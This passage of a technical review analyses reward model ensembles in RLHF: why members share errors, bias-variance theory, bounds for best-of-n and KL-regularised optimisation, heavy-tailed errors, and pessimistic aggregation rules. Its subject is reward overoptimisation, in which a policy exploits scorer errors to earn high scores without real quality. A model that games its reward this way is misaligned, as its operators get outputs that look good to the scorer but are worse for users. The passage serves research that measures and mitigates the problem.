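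Mislabelled pairs behave in much the same way if the mistakes are random. When an annotator clicks the wrong button, every member trains on the wrong label. Individual mistakes matter less with more data, but one systematic effect remains. If a fraction ε of labels flip at random, a true preference probability p becomes (1 − 2ε)p + ε in the data. With ε = 0.1, a score gap of 2 shrinks to about 1.4 in every member, however much data they have. This doesn't change the order of the responses, so it doesn't harm best-of-n, but it makes reinforcement learning less responsive to quality.

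Systematic habits among annotators are a worse problem. If annotators tend to prefer long answers, neat formatting or flattery, the preference data reflect that habit as accurately as they reflect quality. With more comparisons from the same people, every ensemble member learns the habit more precisely. As Afrin and Shihab point out, all the members may then respond to the same spurious feature.

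Reward models can also share errors because they start from the same pretrained network. If that network represents a confidently stated falsehood and a confidently stated truth in nearly the same way, a scoring layer on top can't easily separate them, whatever its random seed. Fine-tuning the whole network can change the representation, but every member still starts from the same weights. In an experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, models from different pretraining runs often picked different summaries, which suggests that the starting weights matter.

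The model class and loss also cause errors. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences. With equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley-Terry loss gives all three responses the same score, so every member of the ensemble makes the same error.

| Source of shared error | Do more comparisons from the same annotators remove it? | What else helps |
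|---|---|---|
| Luck in which comparisons the developer collected | Yes | Separate datasets for the members |
| Random mislabelling | Mostly, though score gaps stay too small | Several labels per pair |
| Annotators' habits | No | Other annotators, or a correction for the habit |
| Pretrained network | In part, if the whole network trains | Members with different pretraining |
| Model class and loss | No | Members with different designs |

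More data can therefore lower the error while making an ensemble less useful. In the worked example, suppose ten times as many comparisons cut both variances tenfold and leave the squared bias at 0.2. A single model's mean squared error drops from 1.0 to 0.28, but the error correlation across responses rises from 0.70 to 0.89, and averaging five members now cuts root-mean-square error by only 4%. A high ρ doesn't indicate a bad reward model, since it may just mean that the errors more data can remove are already gone.

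### Giving each member its own share of the data

If shared comparisons cause the correlation, one remedy is to split the dataset and train each member on its own part. The data variance is then independent between members, but each member trains on less data.

Suppose data variance falls in proportion to 1/N. A member trained on N/K comparisons has K times the data variance, and averaging K independent members divides it by K again. The result is the data variance of one model trained on everything. In the worked example with five members, if seed variance and bias don't depend on the amount of data:

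| Training | Data variance of a member | A member's mean squared error | ρ over datasets and seeds | Mean squared error of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All members use the whole dataset | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Each member uses its own fifth | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.76 |

Splitting removes the correlation and gains nothing. A developer who looked only at ρ would count it a complete success.

Zhang, Duchi and Wainwright (2012), in *Communication-Efficient Algorithms for Statistical Optimization*, studied this procedure as a way to spread a large computation over many machines. For smooth convex losses and a fixed number of parameters, they proved that the average of K separately fitted models has a mean squared error of order

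1/N + (K/N)².

The first term is the rate for one model trained on all the data. The second comes from bias, which is larger when a model is fitted to less data and is not removed by averaging. Splitting matches the full-data rate if K is below about √N (224 for 50,000 comparisons), although the constants can lower the practical limit.

They also devised a correction in which each machine refits its model on a random part of its own data, uses the difference between the two fits to estimate its bias, and subtracts that estimate. This shrinks the second term to (K/N)³. In a test on 240 million search-engine records, the corrected method was clearly better than plain averaging at predicting which advertisements users would click.

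The theorem is about averaging the models' parameters, not their scores. Both methods give the same result for linear scoring layers on one frozen network, because the mean of K linear functions is the linear function with the mean weights. The results differ for deep networks with every layer trained.

In *On the Optimality of Averaging in Distributed Statistical Learning*, Rosenblatt and Nadler (2014) calculated how splitting data among K models and averaging them affects error. With few parameters and plenty of data, splitting doesn't increase the error to leading order, but the leading bias is K times as large as for one model trained on all the data. With many parameters, splitting increases the error even to leading order. In linear regression with p parameters and normally distributed inputs, their formula makes the variance proportional to p/(N − p), which falls faster than 1/N as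 the number of examples N grows. With 2,000 parameters and 50,000 examples, one model fit to all the data gives 2,000/48,000 = 0.042. Five models fit to 10,000 examples each give 2,000/8,000 = 0.25, and averaging them reduces this to 0.050, which is 20% higher than for the single model.

In their simulations, logistic regression lost considerably more than linear regression, which is unfavorable for reward models because they usually use a logistic loss. Their analysis also doesn't cover the case where each part of the data has fewer examples than the model has parameters. They cite earlier work by Shamir and colleagues showing that averaging can then be worse than a single fit by an arbitrarily large factor. A fully fine-tuned reward model has billions of parameters, far more than the number of comparisons it is trained on, though this count may be misleading because the model starts out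 pretrained.

Splitting the data among the members can also reduce variance. If variance falls more slowly than 1/N, say as 1/√N, then each of five members has 2.24 times the data variance of the full model, and their average has 0.45 times as much. Variance can fall this slowly when a model memorises noisy labels, because extra data then add more noise to memorise. But members trained on less data usually have more bias, so whether splitting reduces total error depends on the case.

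### Bootstrap samples

Bootstrapping is a compromise between training every reward model on the full dataset and splitting the dataset among them. Each model trains on N comparisons drawn at random, with replacement, from a dataset of N, so some comparisons appear several times and others not at all. The chance that a given comparison is missing from one model's sample is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37% for large N. Averaging models trained this way is called bagging.

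Two bootstrap samples of the same preference dataset overlap heavily. Each contains about 63% of the distinct comparisons, so about 40% of the dataset lands in both samples and 14% in neither. Both samples also reflect the original dataset's sampling error, mislabelled pairs and annotators' habits.

Estimating a mean shows how bootstrap resampling affects error. The plain average of N independent measurements, each with variance v, has variance v/N. The average of a bootstrap sample has variance of about 2v/N, half from the original data and half from the resampling. Two bootstrap averages share the first half, so their correlation ρ is 0.5, whereas without resampling they would be identical and ρ would be 1. The mean of five bootstrap averages has variance 1.2v/N, and adding more brings the variance closer to v/N but never below that of the plain average.

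Bagging can help when a small change in the data produces a very different model, as with decision trees. *When do Random Forests work?* (2025) shows that the variance of a large bagged ensemble of trees is roughly one tree's variance times the correlation between two trees. Random forests also restrict the splits that each tree may consider, which makes the trees less alike but increases bias. In the paper's simulations, this restriction always reduced the ensemble's variance.

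Bagging improves ensembles of trees, but it doesn't reliably improve ensembles of neural networks. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) cites five studies in which bagging or similar ways of raising diversity could harm ensembles of deep networks. A large network can fit its whole training set, so it loses information when bagging leaves out 37% of the comparisons, and its random seed already supplies some of the variation that trees get from resampling.

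### Exactly solved models

Researchers can calculate the data variance and seed variance from first principles for a simplified network called a random-feature model, but not for real networks. The model's first layer has random weights that never change, and training fits only the last layer. The random first layer corresponds to the seed.

Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, solved such a model in the limit of many examples, inputs and features. They first dealt with an ambiguity in the two-way split. Neal and colleagues had averaged over seeds first, as in the derivation above, and called the remaining variance "variance due to optimization". Averaging over datasets first would count some of that variance as "variance due to sampling" instead. This part is an interaction, which arises only from the combination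 of a particular seed and a particular dataset.

They therefore use three terms: V_P for the seed alone, V_D for the data alone and V_PD for the interaction. If one trains a model for every combination of k_P seeds and k_D independent datasets and averages them all, the variance is

V_P/k_P + V_D/k_D + V_PD/(k_P k_D).

In the worked example, the data variance V_D is 0.5. If the seed variance of 0.3 consists of 0.1 from the seed alone and 0.2 from the interaction, averaging over five seeds on one dataset leaves a variance of 0.56, of which 0.5 comes from the data. Averaging over five full-sized datasets with one shared seed leaves 0.24, of which 0.1 comes from the seed. When members share a dataset or a seed, averaging does not reduce the variance due to that source alone. The pretrained network behaves like a shared part of the seed, so reward models that all started from the same network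 would not be fully independent even if they were trained on separate datasets.

The error from label noise divides the same way. Averaging over seeds removes the part that depends on the noise, the data and the seed together, but does not reduce the part that depends only on the noise and the data.

d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, reached the same picture with a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, which they checked against simulations. They varied the number of features relative to the number of training examples. When the two are equal, the model can only just fit every example, and the variance from seeds and from label noise becomes enormous. Ensembles help most there. With more features than that, seed variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/width, while data variance and bias stay level. Some variance from label noise also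 remains at any width.

Wider models therefore have a higher ρ. As seed variance vanishes, ensemble members trained on the same dataset make the same predictions, so averaging them doesn't remove the errors that come from that dataset. Adlam and Pennington found that, for wide models, averaging over datasets reduces variance more efficiently than averaging over seeds. Their datasets are drawn independently, so doing this for a reward model would mean paying for new annotations.

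d'Ascoli and colleagues also compared two members that share all the data with two that get half each. With a signal ten times as strong as the label noise, sharing was better for very wide models. With signal and noise equally strong, splitting was better, because two halves contain different wrong labels and averaging cancels some of their effect. This counts in favour of splitting preference data, since the labels are so noisy. But the comparison used almost no regularisation, so the models fitted every wrong label exactly. Regularising a single model more strongly also limits the damage from wrong labels, and may recover much of the same benefit.

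These results strictly hold only for "lazy" training, in which a network's weights stay close to their starting values. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained five-layer networks on a two-class image task. When training was close to lazy, the error of an ensemble of 20 networks levelled off once the networks were wide enough to fit the training set, as the theory predicts. When training was further from lazy, the ensemble's error dipped near that width and then rose again as the networks got wider.

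### An ensemble or one larger model

If averaging over seeds and widening a network remove the same variance, an ensemble might have no advantage over one larger model. Dern and colleagues proved a version of this for random-feature models that have more features than training examples and fit one shared dataset exactly. The average of infinitely many such models matches a single infinitely wide model on every input. With a small amount of regularisation, the two remain close.

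For finite budgets, an ensemble of M models with D features each has the same average prediction as one model with M × D features, and the variance of each is roughly inversely proportional to the total number of features. In experiments on Californian house prices, ensembles and single models with equal budgets had nearly the same error, both for random-feature models and for ensembles of small neural networks trained on 12,000 examples.

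As a seed-only ensemble grows, its error falls toward that of one very wide model trained on the same data. In the worked example, that error is 0.7, the sum of bias and data variance. Ensembles can still help, because widening a model does reduce error and several small models may be easier to train than one large one. d'Ascoli and colleagues found that two models beat one of twice the width in some settings, because doubling the width can bring a model to the point where it only just fits the data. In the settings they plotted, an infinitely large ensemble also beat a single model with the best possible regularisation.

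None of these theorems covers a pretrained language model fine-tuned with a logistic loss. The equivalence between averaging models and widening a single one also fails when the models are too small to fit their training data, as with a scoring layer of 2,048 weights trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. Averaging such models acts like extra regularisation and can produce a predictor that widening a single model would not.

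Dern and colleagues also conclude that if the members' average is the infinitely wide model, their disagreement measures how far a typical member is from that model. It indicates how much a score would change with a larger network, not with different preference data. In the worked example, five members that share a dataset have an expected disagreement of 0.24. The squared error of their mean is 0.76, and 0.70 of that does not affect the disagreement.

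When ensemble members are trained on separate data, their disagreement reveals some of the variance that comes from their training data. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) divided 89,625 labelled comparisons among five models so that no two trained on the same prompt, then sorted held-out comparisons into ten equal groups by how much the models disagreed. The ensemble's accuracy fell steadily from 92.0% in the group with the least disagreement to 59.4% in the group with the most. But disagreement predicted errors only moderately well. The models disagreed more on an incorrect verdict than on a correct one 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even in the group where the five models agreed most closely, their average picked the wrong response in 8% of cases.

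## Theory of optimising a policy against the average

Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler showed this in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) for decisions based on estimates such as a project's net present value. Best-of-n has the same problem. Suppose 64 responses are equally good, and the ensemble mean scores each with an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-n then selects the response with the largest positive error, which averages about 2.3 for 64 responses and about 3.2 for 1,024.

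Selection also depends on a small part of the score distribution. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write Q(u) for the average quality of responses at quantile u of the score, so that Q(0.99) describes responses that outscore 99% of the others. The average quality of the best of n is then

∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time. Drawing more candidates can lower quality only if Q decreases over some range, meaning that some higher-scoring responses are worse on average than lower-scoring ones.

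### Reinforcement learning on the ensemble mean

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight λ ideally multiplies each response's probability by e^(score/λ), up to a constant. If the score is target quality plus an error, the multiplier is e^(quality/λ) × e^(error/λ). Overrating a response by 1 therefore multiplies its probability relative to an error-free response by 2.7 when λ = 1 and by 148 when λ = 0.2. For an ensemble mean, e^(error/λ) is the product of two factors, one for the shared error and one for the average member-specific error. Adding members brings the second factor towards 1 but leaves the first unchanged.

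*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that the gap in quality between the policy trained on the mean of K reward models and the policy trained on s̄, the expected score of a member, shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The theorem assumes that scores are bounded and that the members are independent draws from one distribution, such as training runs with different seeds. As K grows, the policy's quality approaches that of the ideal policy for the given λ if s̄ equals target quality, or that of the policy that is ideal for the biased score if s̄ is biased.

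When the members share a preference dataset D and differ in their seeds, s̄ is m(D), the average over seeds. Adding members then brings the policy closer to one that exploits every error in m(D).

The proof works with one prompt at a time. Let q be target quality, and let w_r be the factor by which training on a score r multiplies a response's probability. This factor averages 1 over the starting policy's responses, so the gain in quality from training is the covariance of q and w_r over those responses. The difference in quality between training on r and training on another score s is therefore

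Cov(q, w_r − w_s) ≤ SD(q) × SD(w_r − w_s),

where SD is the standard deviation and the inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The next step moves gradually from s to r and adds up the changes in the policy along the way, which gives

SD(w_r − w_s) ≤ (W/λ) × RMS(r − s).

Here RMS is the root-mean-square difference between the scores, and W is the largest factor by which any policy along the way multiplies any response's probability. Now let r be the ensemble mean and s be s̄. The members are independent, so the cross terms vanish as they did in the square-root-of-K derivation, and RMS(r − s) is at most about τ/√K, where τ is the root-mean-square distance of one member from s̄. The quality gap is then at most

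(W/λ) × SD(q) × τ/√K.

Only the last step requires independent members. If s is target quality and the members' errors have correlation ρ, τ/√K becomes σ√(1/K + ((K − 1)/K)ρ). As K grows, this levels off at σ√ρ, so the bound on lost quality no longer goes to zero.

The constant W/λ can be enormous. If all scores lie between −B and B, then W is at most e^(2B/λ). For B = 1:

| KL penalty λ | Largest possible W/λ |
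|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 109 |
| 0.2 | 110,000 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 billion |

Halving λ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the bound by 15, and offsetting this would take 218 times as many members. Suppose SD(q) and τ are both 0.3 and quality lies between −1 and 1. Quality then can't fall by more than 2, so the theorem guarantees nothing until K reaches 25 at λ = 0.5, or about 25 million at λ = 0.2. W also can't exceed one divided by the starting policy's probability for its least likely response, but that limit is extremely large for a paragraph of text.

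The actual loss may be far smaller than this worst case. If the error is independent of quality across responses, the factor e^(error/λ) cancels out of the average quality. Training on the noisy score then gives the same average quality as training on target quality with the same λ, although the policy moves further from its starting point. If quality and the error of the mean are also normally distributed, with variances V and v, the gain in average quality is V/λ regardless of v, but the KL divergence is (V + v)/(2λ²). For a given KL divergence, the gain is therefore √(V/(V + v)) times what a perfect scorer would achieve. If V and each member's error variance are both 1, that fraction is 71% for one model, 79% for five models at ρ = 0.5, 82% for infinitely many at ρ = 0.5, and 91% for five models with uncorrelated errors.

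The preference data also put a ceiling on the gain. In a model by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, response qualities are independent normal draws, and a policy can learn about them only from M comparisons. The gain over the starting policy, in standard deviations of quality, is at most

√(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. This holds however one uses the comparisons, so training more reward models on them can't raise the ceiling. Collecting more comparisons raises it very slowly. With p = 1, going from 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons moves the part of the ceiling set by the data from 4.8 to 5.3 standard deviations. However, the model leaves out anything a pretrained network already knows about quality, so a real ensemble could do better than the formula allows.

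### Bounds for best-of-n

For best-of-n, Afrin and Shihab bound both the winner's overstatement, which is its score minus its target quality, and the regret, which is the quality lost by not picking the best of the n candidates. Let ē be the error of the ensemble mean on one candidate, with any offset that is constant for the prompt removed. They assume that, for every number t,

average of e^(tē) ≤ e^(t²v/2).

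Errors that satisfy this are called sub-Gaussian because, roughly, large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution. For normal errors, v is the variance of ē, but it may have to be larger for other sub-Gaussian errors.

The bound on overstatement takes a few lines. The winner's error is at most the largest of the n errors. For any positive t, e^(t × largest error) is one of the n terms e^(tē), so it is no larger than their sum, which averages at most n × e^(t²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the largest error averages at most (log n)/t + tv/2. The best choice of t is √(2 log n / v), which gives

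expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log n),

with log the natural logarithm. If the members have offsets for the prompt, their average is added to the overstatement.

For the regret, compare the winner with the best candidate. The winner scored at least as high, so its error must exceed the best candidate's error by at least the quality lost. That difference can't be more than the gap between the largest and smallest of the n errors, so

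expected regret ≤ 2√(2v log n).

The offset cancels here. For a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ instead of on average, log n becomes log(n/δ) in the first bound and log(2n/δ) in the second.

Neither proof requires the candidates' errors to be independent. Both bounds also hold if each new candidate depends on the scores of earlier ones, provided the sub-Gaussian condition still holds given all earlier candidates and their scores. Reinforcement learning can easily break that condition, because once a policy has learned to write the kind of response that the ensemble overrates, the errors on its next responses no longer average zero.

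Afrin and Shihab show that √(2v log n) is asymptotically tight for the largest of n independent normal errors. They do not show that the bounds on overstatement and regret are tight in general, and both quantities are often much smaller than their bounds. For example, if quality is normal with a variance of 1, v is 0.6 and n is 1,024, the expected overstatement is about 1.5, against a bound of 2.9, and the expected regret is about 0.7, against a bound of 5.8. In their simulations with normal errors, across 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and n, the average regret never exceeded 12% of its bound.

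### How many more candidates an ensemble allows

The bounds depend on v log n, so a lower error variance allows more candidates for the same bound. For a single reward model with error variance σ², the bound on overstatement is 2.9σ at n = 64. Five models at ρ = 0.5 have v = 0.6σ², so they reach the same bound when 0.6 × log n = log 64, which gives n = 1,024. If the five models' errors were uncorrelated, v would be 0.2σ², and they would reach that bound at n = 64⁵, about a billion.

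In general, the matching n is 64 raised to the power of the effective number of models:

| ρ | Candidates with K = 5 | Candidates with no limit on K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 billion | No limit |
| 0.1 | 2.8 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 0.3 | 12,700 | 1.0 million |
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| 0.7 | 238 | 380 |
| 0.9 | 92 | 102 |

Correlation affects the number of candidates allowed far more than it affects the root-mean-square error. Going from ρ = 0 to ρ = 0.5 raises the root-mean-square error of five models by a factor of 1.7, but it cuts the number of candidates they allow by a factor of a million. Five models at ρ = 0.5 still allow sixteen times as many candidates as one model. At ρ = 0.9, even an unlimited number of models allows only 1.6 times as many as one model. These figures compare upper bounds for normal errors, so two systems with the same bound can have different actual errors.

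### Heavier tails

All of this depends on extreme errors being very rare. Gui and colleagues study a bounded target quality plus an independent error, and ask what a very high score reveals about quality. Suppose half the responses are good, with quality 1, and half are bad, with quality 0. The table gives the odds that a response with a certain score is good, for three error distributions:

| Score | Normal, standard deviation 1 | Laplace, scale 1 | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom |
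|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 5 | 90 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 10 | 13,000 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Limit | Certainly good | 2.7 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

A bad response needs one more point of error than a good response to get the same score. Under a normal distribution, that extra point becomes less and less likely as the score rises, so very high scores almost always belong to good responses. Under a Laplace distribution, each extra point reduces the likelihood by the same factor, so the share of good responses at high scores levels off, here at 73%. Under Student's t, an extra point barely changes the likelihood once the error is huge, so as n grows, the quality of the winner rises at first and then falls back to that of a random response.

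Even if quality rises up to the largest n a developer has tried, it may fall at a larger n. In Gui and colleagues' simulations, quality began to fall before n = 512 when the errors followed a Student's t distribution with six or fewer degrees of freedom, but it was still rising at n = 512 with thirty degrees of freedom.

Optimisation can also reduce quality when errors are normally distributed, if their size depends on the quality of the response. When the errors are largest on bad responses, nearly all the highest scores go to bad responses, and best-of-n with a large n does worse than picking at random. In one simulation where such errors made quality fall, the score still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

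How much averaging helps depends on the distribution. The mean of five independent Laplace errors has a tail that falls off five times as fast, which raises the limiting odds from 2.7:1 to 148:1. The mean of five independent Student's t errors with three degrees of freedom exceeds a very high threshold about 1/25 as often as a single error, but its tail has the same shape, so quality still eventually returns to the base average. If the members share the heavy-tailed error, averaging doesn't change its tail.

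Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a similar division in reinforcement learning. Suppose a score has a heavy tail, exceeding t with probability 1/t³. A policy could raise the share of responses scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand. This adds about 1.5 to the average score for a KL divergence of only 0.013, and hardly changes average quality, since 99.9% of responses stay the same. Higher thresholds allow an arbitrarily high average score at a KL divergence close to zero. This fails when the score is normally distributed, because the KL divergence required grows with the threshold. They also proved that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit.

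The scores of real reward models look light-tailed so far. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the scores were approximately normal. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues think the other condition, that error is independent of quality, probably fails in practice.

Developers can also cap the scores, so that no error exceeds some limit c. For this case, Afrin and Shihab prove a bound that doesn't assume sub-Gaussian errors with a known v. With v now the actual variance of the mean's error, the overstatement, apart from the prompt offset, is with probability 1 − δ at most

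√(2v log(n/δ)) + (c/3) log(n/δ).

Averaging shrinks the first term, but it shrinks the second only if it also lowers c. With v = 0.04, c = 1, n = 1,024 and δ = 0.05, the terms are 0.9 and 3.3. Their sum, 4.2, is useless as a guarantee because no error can exceed 1.

### What disagreement measures

A developer who can't measure the ensemble's error directly might use disagreement as a warning sign. To see what it measures, write member i's score for a response as

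sᵢ = q + c + uᵢ,

where q is target quality, c is the shared error and uᵢ is the member-specific error. The ensemble mean is q + c + ū, where ū is the average of the uᵢ. Subtracting it from sᵢ leaves uᵢ − ū, so disagreement is the average of (uᵢ − ū)². Neither q nor c appears in it. Its expected value is ((K − 1)/K) × Var(u), or σ²(1 − ρ)(K − 1)/K, since Var(u) = (1 − ρ)σ².

Low disagreement can therefore occur with a large error. For example, in an ensemble of five models that each have an error variance of 1, the expected disagreement is 0.08 and the mean's error variance is 0.92 if ρ = 0.9. If ρ = 0, the expected disagreement is 0.8 and the mean's error variance is 0.2. The two quantities add up to σ², so a developer choosing between two ensembles with the same σ² would get the larger error variance by picking the one with less expected disagreement.

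Disagreement is more useful for comparing responses under one ensemble, because σ² may vary from response to response. If ρ stays at 0.5 while σ² varies, five models have an expected disagreement of 0.4σ², and their average has an error variance of 0.6σ². Both grow with σ², so responses with more disagreement tend to have larger errors, including larger shared errors. The exception is responses on which ρ is close to 1, where the models may disagree little even if their errors are large.

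Measured disagreement is distorted when members have different constant offsets on a prompt. If one member scores every response to a prompt 3 points higher than the others do, the members appear to disagree about all of them. Disagreement rises further when that member also overrates a particular response, and falls when it underrates one. Subtracting each member's average score for the prompt removes the offsets.

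### Why scores can't reveal shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores can recover shared error. They take any function h of the response that averages zero over the candidates, then replace target quality q with q + h and every member's error eᵢ with eᵢ − h. Each score is still q + eᵢ, so every statistic computed from the scores is unchanged, but the error of the ensemble mean falls by h on every response.

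For example, suppose three models score a long answer 8.8, 9.0 and 9.2, and a short answer 6.9, 7.0 and 7.1. Here are three possibilities for the truth:

| Quality of long answer | Quality of short answer | Error of the mean (long, short) | Result of picking the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | 0, 0 | Better answer |
| 8 | 8 | +1, −1 | No difference |
| 7 | 9 | +2, −2 | Worse answer |

The scores and the disagreement are identical in all three rows. Adding a fourth model that also scores the answers 9 and 7 wouldn't help tell the rows apart.

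Estimating shared error therefore requires either outside evidence about quality or an assumption that rules out some choices of h. Noisy labels can be enough. If each response has two labels with independent noise, one can measure one member's error against the first label and another member's error against the second. Multiplying the two errors and averaging over responses gives the covariance of the members' errors, because the label noise averages out. The method fails if the labels share a bias, as labels from two related language models might.

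### Taking the minimum or penalising disagreement

Instead of the mean, some developers use the lowest of the members' scores, or the mean minus a multiple of the disagreement. The aim is to avoid responses that some members rate highly and others don't. In the notation above, the two rules give

minimum = q + c + (lowest uᵢ)

mean − a × disagreement = q + c + ū − a × disagreement.

Both rules contain all of the shared error c, just as the mean does. The same is true of any rule, including the median, that goes up by 1 when every member's score goes up by 1. If every member overrates a response by 2, the rule also overrates it by 2, minus any penalty for disagreement. These rules can reduce shared error only indirectly, by steering selection away from responses where members disagree and also share a large error.

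The two rules are closely related. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) notes that the expected minimum of K normal scores is their mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation. The multiple depends only on K, rising from about 1.2 for five members to 3.0 for 500, so taking the minimum of more members amounts to a larger penalty.

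Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can put more weight on the members with low scores, but pays a price of λ per unit of KL divergence from equal weights. The lowest effective score the adversary can achieve is

−λ × log(average of e^(−sᵢ/λ)).

With a very large λ this is the mean, and with a very small λ it is the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, it is exactly the mean minus variance/(2λ), which is the disagreement penalty. They use the same λ as in the KL penalty on the policy, which removes the need to tune the size of the disagreement penalty, though they note that the two could differ. For five members that score a response 9, 9, 9, 9 and 4:

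| λ | Exact formula | Mean − disagreement/(2λ) |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 4.4 | 0 |

In the last row, the disagreement penalty gives a score far below the lowest member's score, so the penalty is too large when λ is small and the scores aren't normally distributed.

The best argument for these rules is that members may disagree more on unfamiliar responses. Training pulls their scores together on the responses in the preference data, but each member extrapolates differently elsewhere. An and colleagues observed this in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns only from recorded data. Their ensembles of networks predicted the long-run value of actions in simulated robot control. The members disagreed much more about random actions than about recorded ones, so taking the minimum mostly penalised actions that the data didn't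 cover. Aouad and colleagues cite a related theoretical result by Zhu and colleagues for rewards learned from comparisons. A policy trained on the most likely reward estimate can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, as long as the data cover the right responses.

The minimum also works well against rare, extreme errors by single members. Suppose the errors of five members are independent and follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, and each member has a 1 in 1,000 chance of overrating a response by more than some large amount. The mean has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of overrating the response by more than that amount. The minimum has a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance, because all five members would have to do so at once.

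If errors are normal and equally large on every response, taking the minimum score or penalising disagreement only adds noise. For five members at ρ = 0.5, the error variance of the minimum is 0.72σ² after removing its constant downward shift, compared with 0.6σ² for the mean. A disagreement penalty adds noise because five scores give a poor estimate of variance. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error of that estimate at 71% of the true variance. Selection then favours responses on which the members agreed by chance.

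Ensemble members may also extrapolate in the same way. An and colleagues proved that if the members' predictions change in nearly the same direction as one moves away from the data, the members hardly disagree on some unfamiliar actions, so taking the minimum of their predictions hardly penalises those actions. On one task, An and colleagues needed 500 networks for stable learning. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network could easily have this problem.

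One can also penalise unfamiliar responses without using ensemble disagreement. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical responses. Its predictions are worse on unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the score. In a simplified linear setting, and under assumptions they describe as fairly strong, they prove that this beats plain best-of-n by a margin that grows at least as fast as √(log n). Because the penalty doesn't depend on disagreement, it can lower the score of an unusual response that every member of an ensemble would overrate. It doesn't protect against shared errors on ordinary responses, such as a preference for length learned from the annotators.

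## Experiments with a simulated judge

To check these predictions, researchers need to know the target quality of very many responses. Coste and colleagues drew up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, or up to 12.5 million in all, far more than people could read. Most early experiments with reward model ensembles therefore used another model as the judge.

### A gold reward model in place of people

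Gao and colleagues introduced the usual design because human preference data cost too much for a careful study of overoptimisation. A large gold reward model scores pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair is labelled preferred. The researchers train smaller reward models on these labels, optimise a policy against them, and score its responses with the gold model. The gold score defines the target quality, so they can measure the smaller models' error on any response, including strange ones that only a heavily optimised policy would produce.

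The smaller models can still share errors, but the design leaves out the systematic errors of human annotators. For example, a gold model that learned from people may favour long answers. The experiment treats that preference as part of the target quality, so a reward model that copies it makes no error.

Measuring error against the gold model can make averaging look more useful than it is. Suppose the gold score equals true quality plus an unrelated error with a variance of 0.5, and five reward models reproduce the gold score with errors that have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.3. Averaging cuts root-mean-square error against the gold score by 34%. Against true quality, each reward model's error also includes the gold model's error, so the correlation rises to 0.53 and averaging cuts the error by only 21%.

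A noisy judge that was not used in training has the opposite effect. It makes the reward models' errors look more correlated than they are, through the spurious shared error that Afrin and Shihab describe. With the same variances, a true correlation of 0.3 would look like 0.53.

A gold model is also more consistent than people are, so some researchers swap a share of its labels at random. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that uses prompted language models as annotators, the win rate kept rising with the number of samples when no noise was added. It eventually fell when enough labels were swapped, and 25% was the smallest share tried that caused this. Coste and colleagues also found overoptimisation under best-of-n hard to observe without noise.

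Much of the overoptimisation in these experiments therefore comes from random mislabelling. Such mislabelling favours ensembles because members with different seeds fit wrong labels somewhat differently.

### Five members with different seeds

Coste and colleagues were the first to test ensembles against overoptimisation in language models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their gold model 7 billion, and their reward models 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The policy answered each of 46,000 instructions twice, and the gold model labelled the pairs. They trained some reward models on these labels and others on a copy with 25% of the labels swapped, to imitate disagreement among annotators. The reward models picked the preferred response in 60–75% of held-out pairs.

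The five members of an ensemble shared their pretrained network, its first round of fine-tuning and every comparison, including the swapped ones. They differed only in the seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. The seed still affected whether a model overoptimised. Among the 44-million-parameter models, the one with the highest loss on held-out pairs did not overoptimise, while others with a lower loss did.

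The researchers combined the members' scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the disagreement. They compared each method with the average result from using each of the five models alone.

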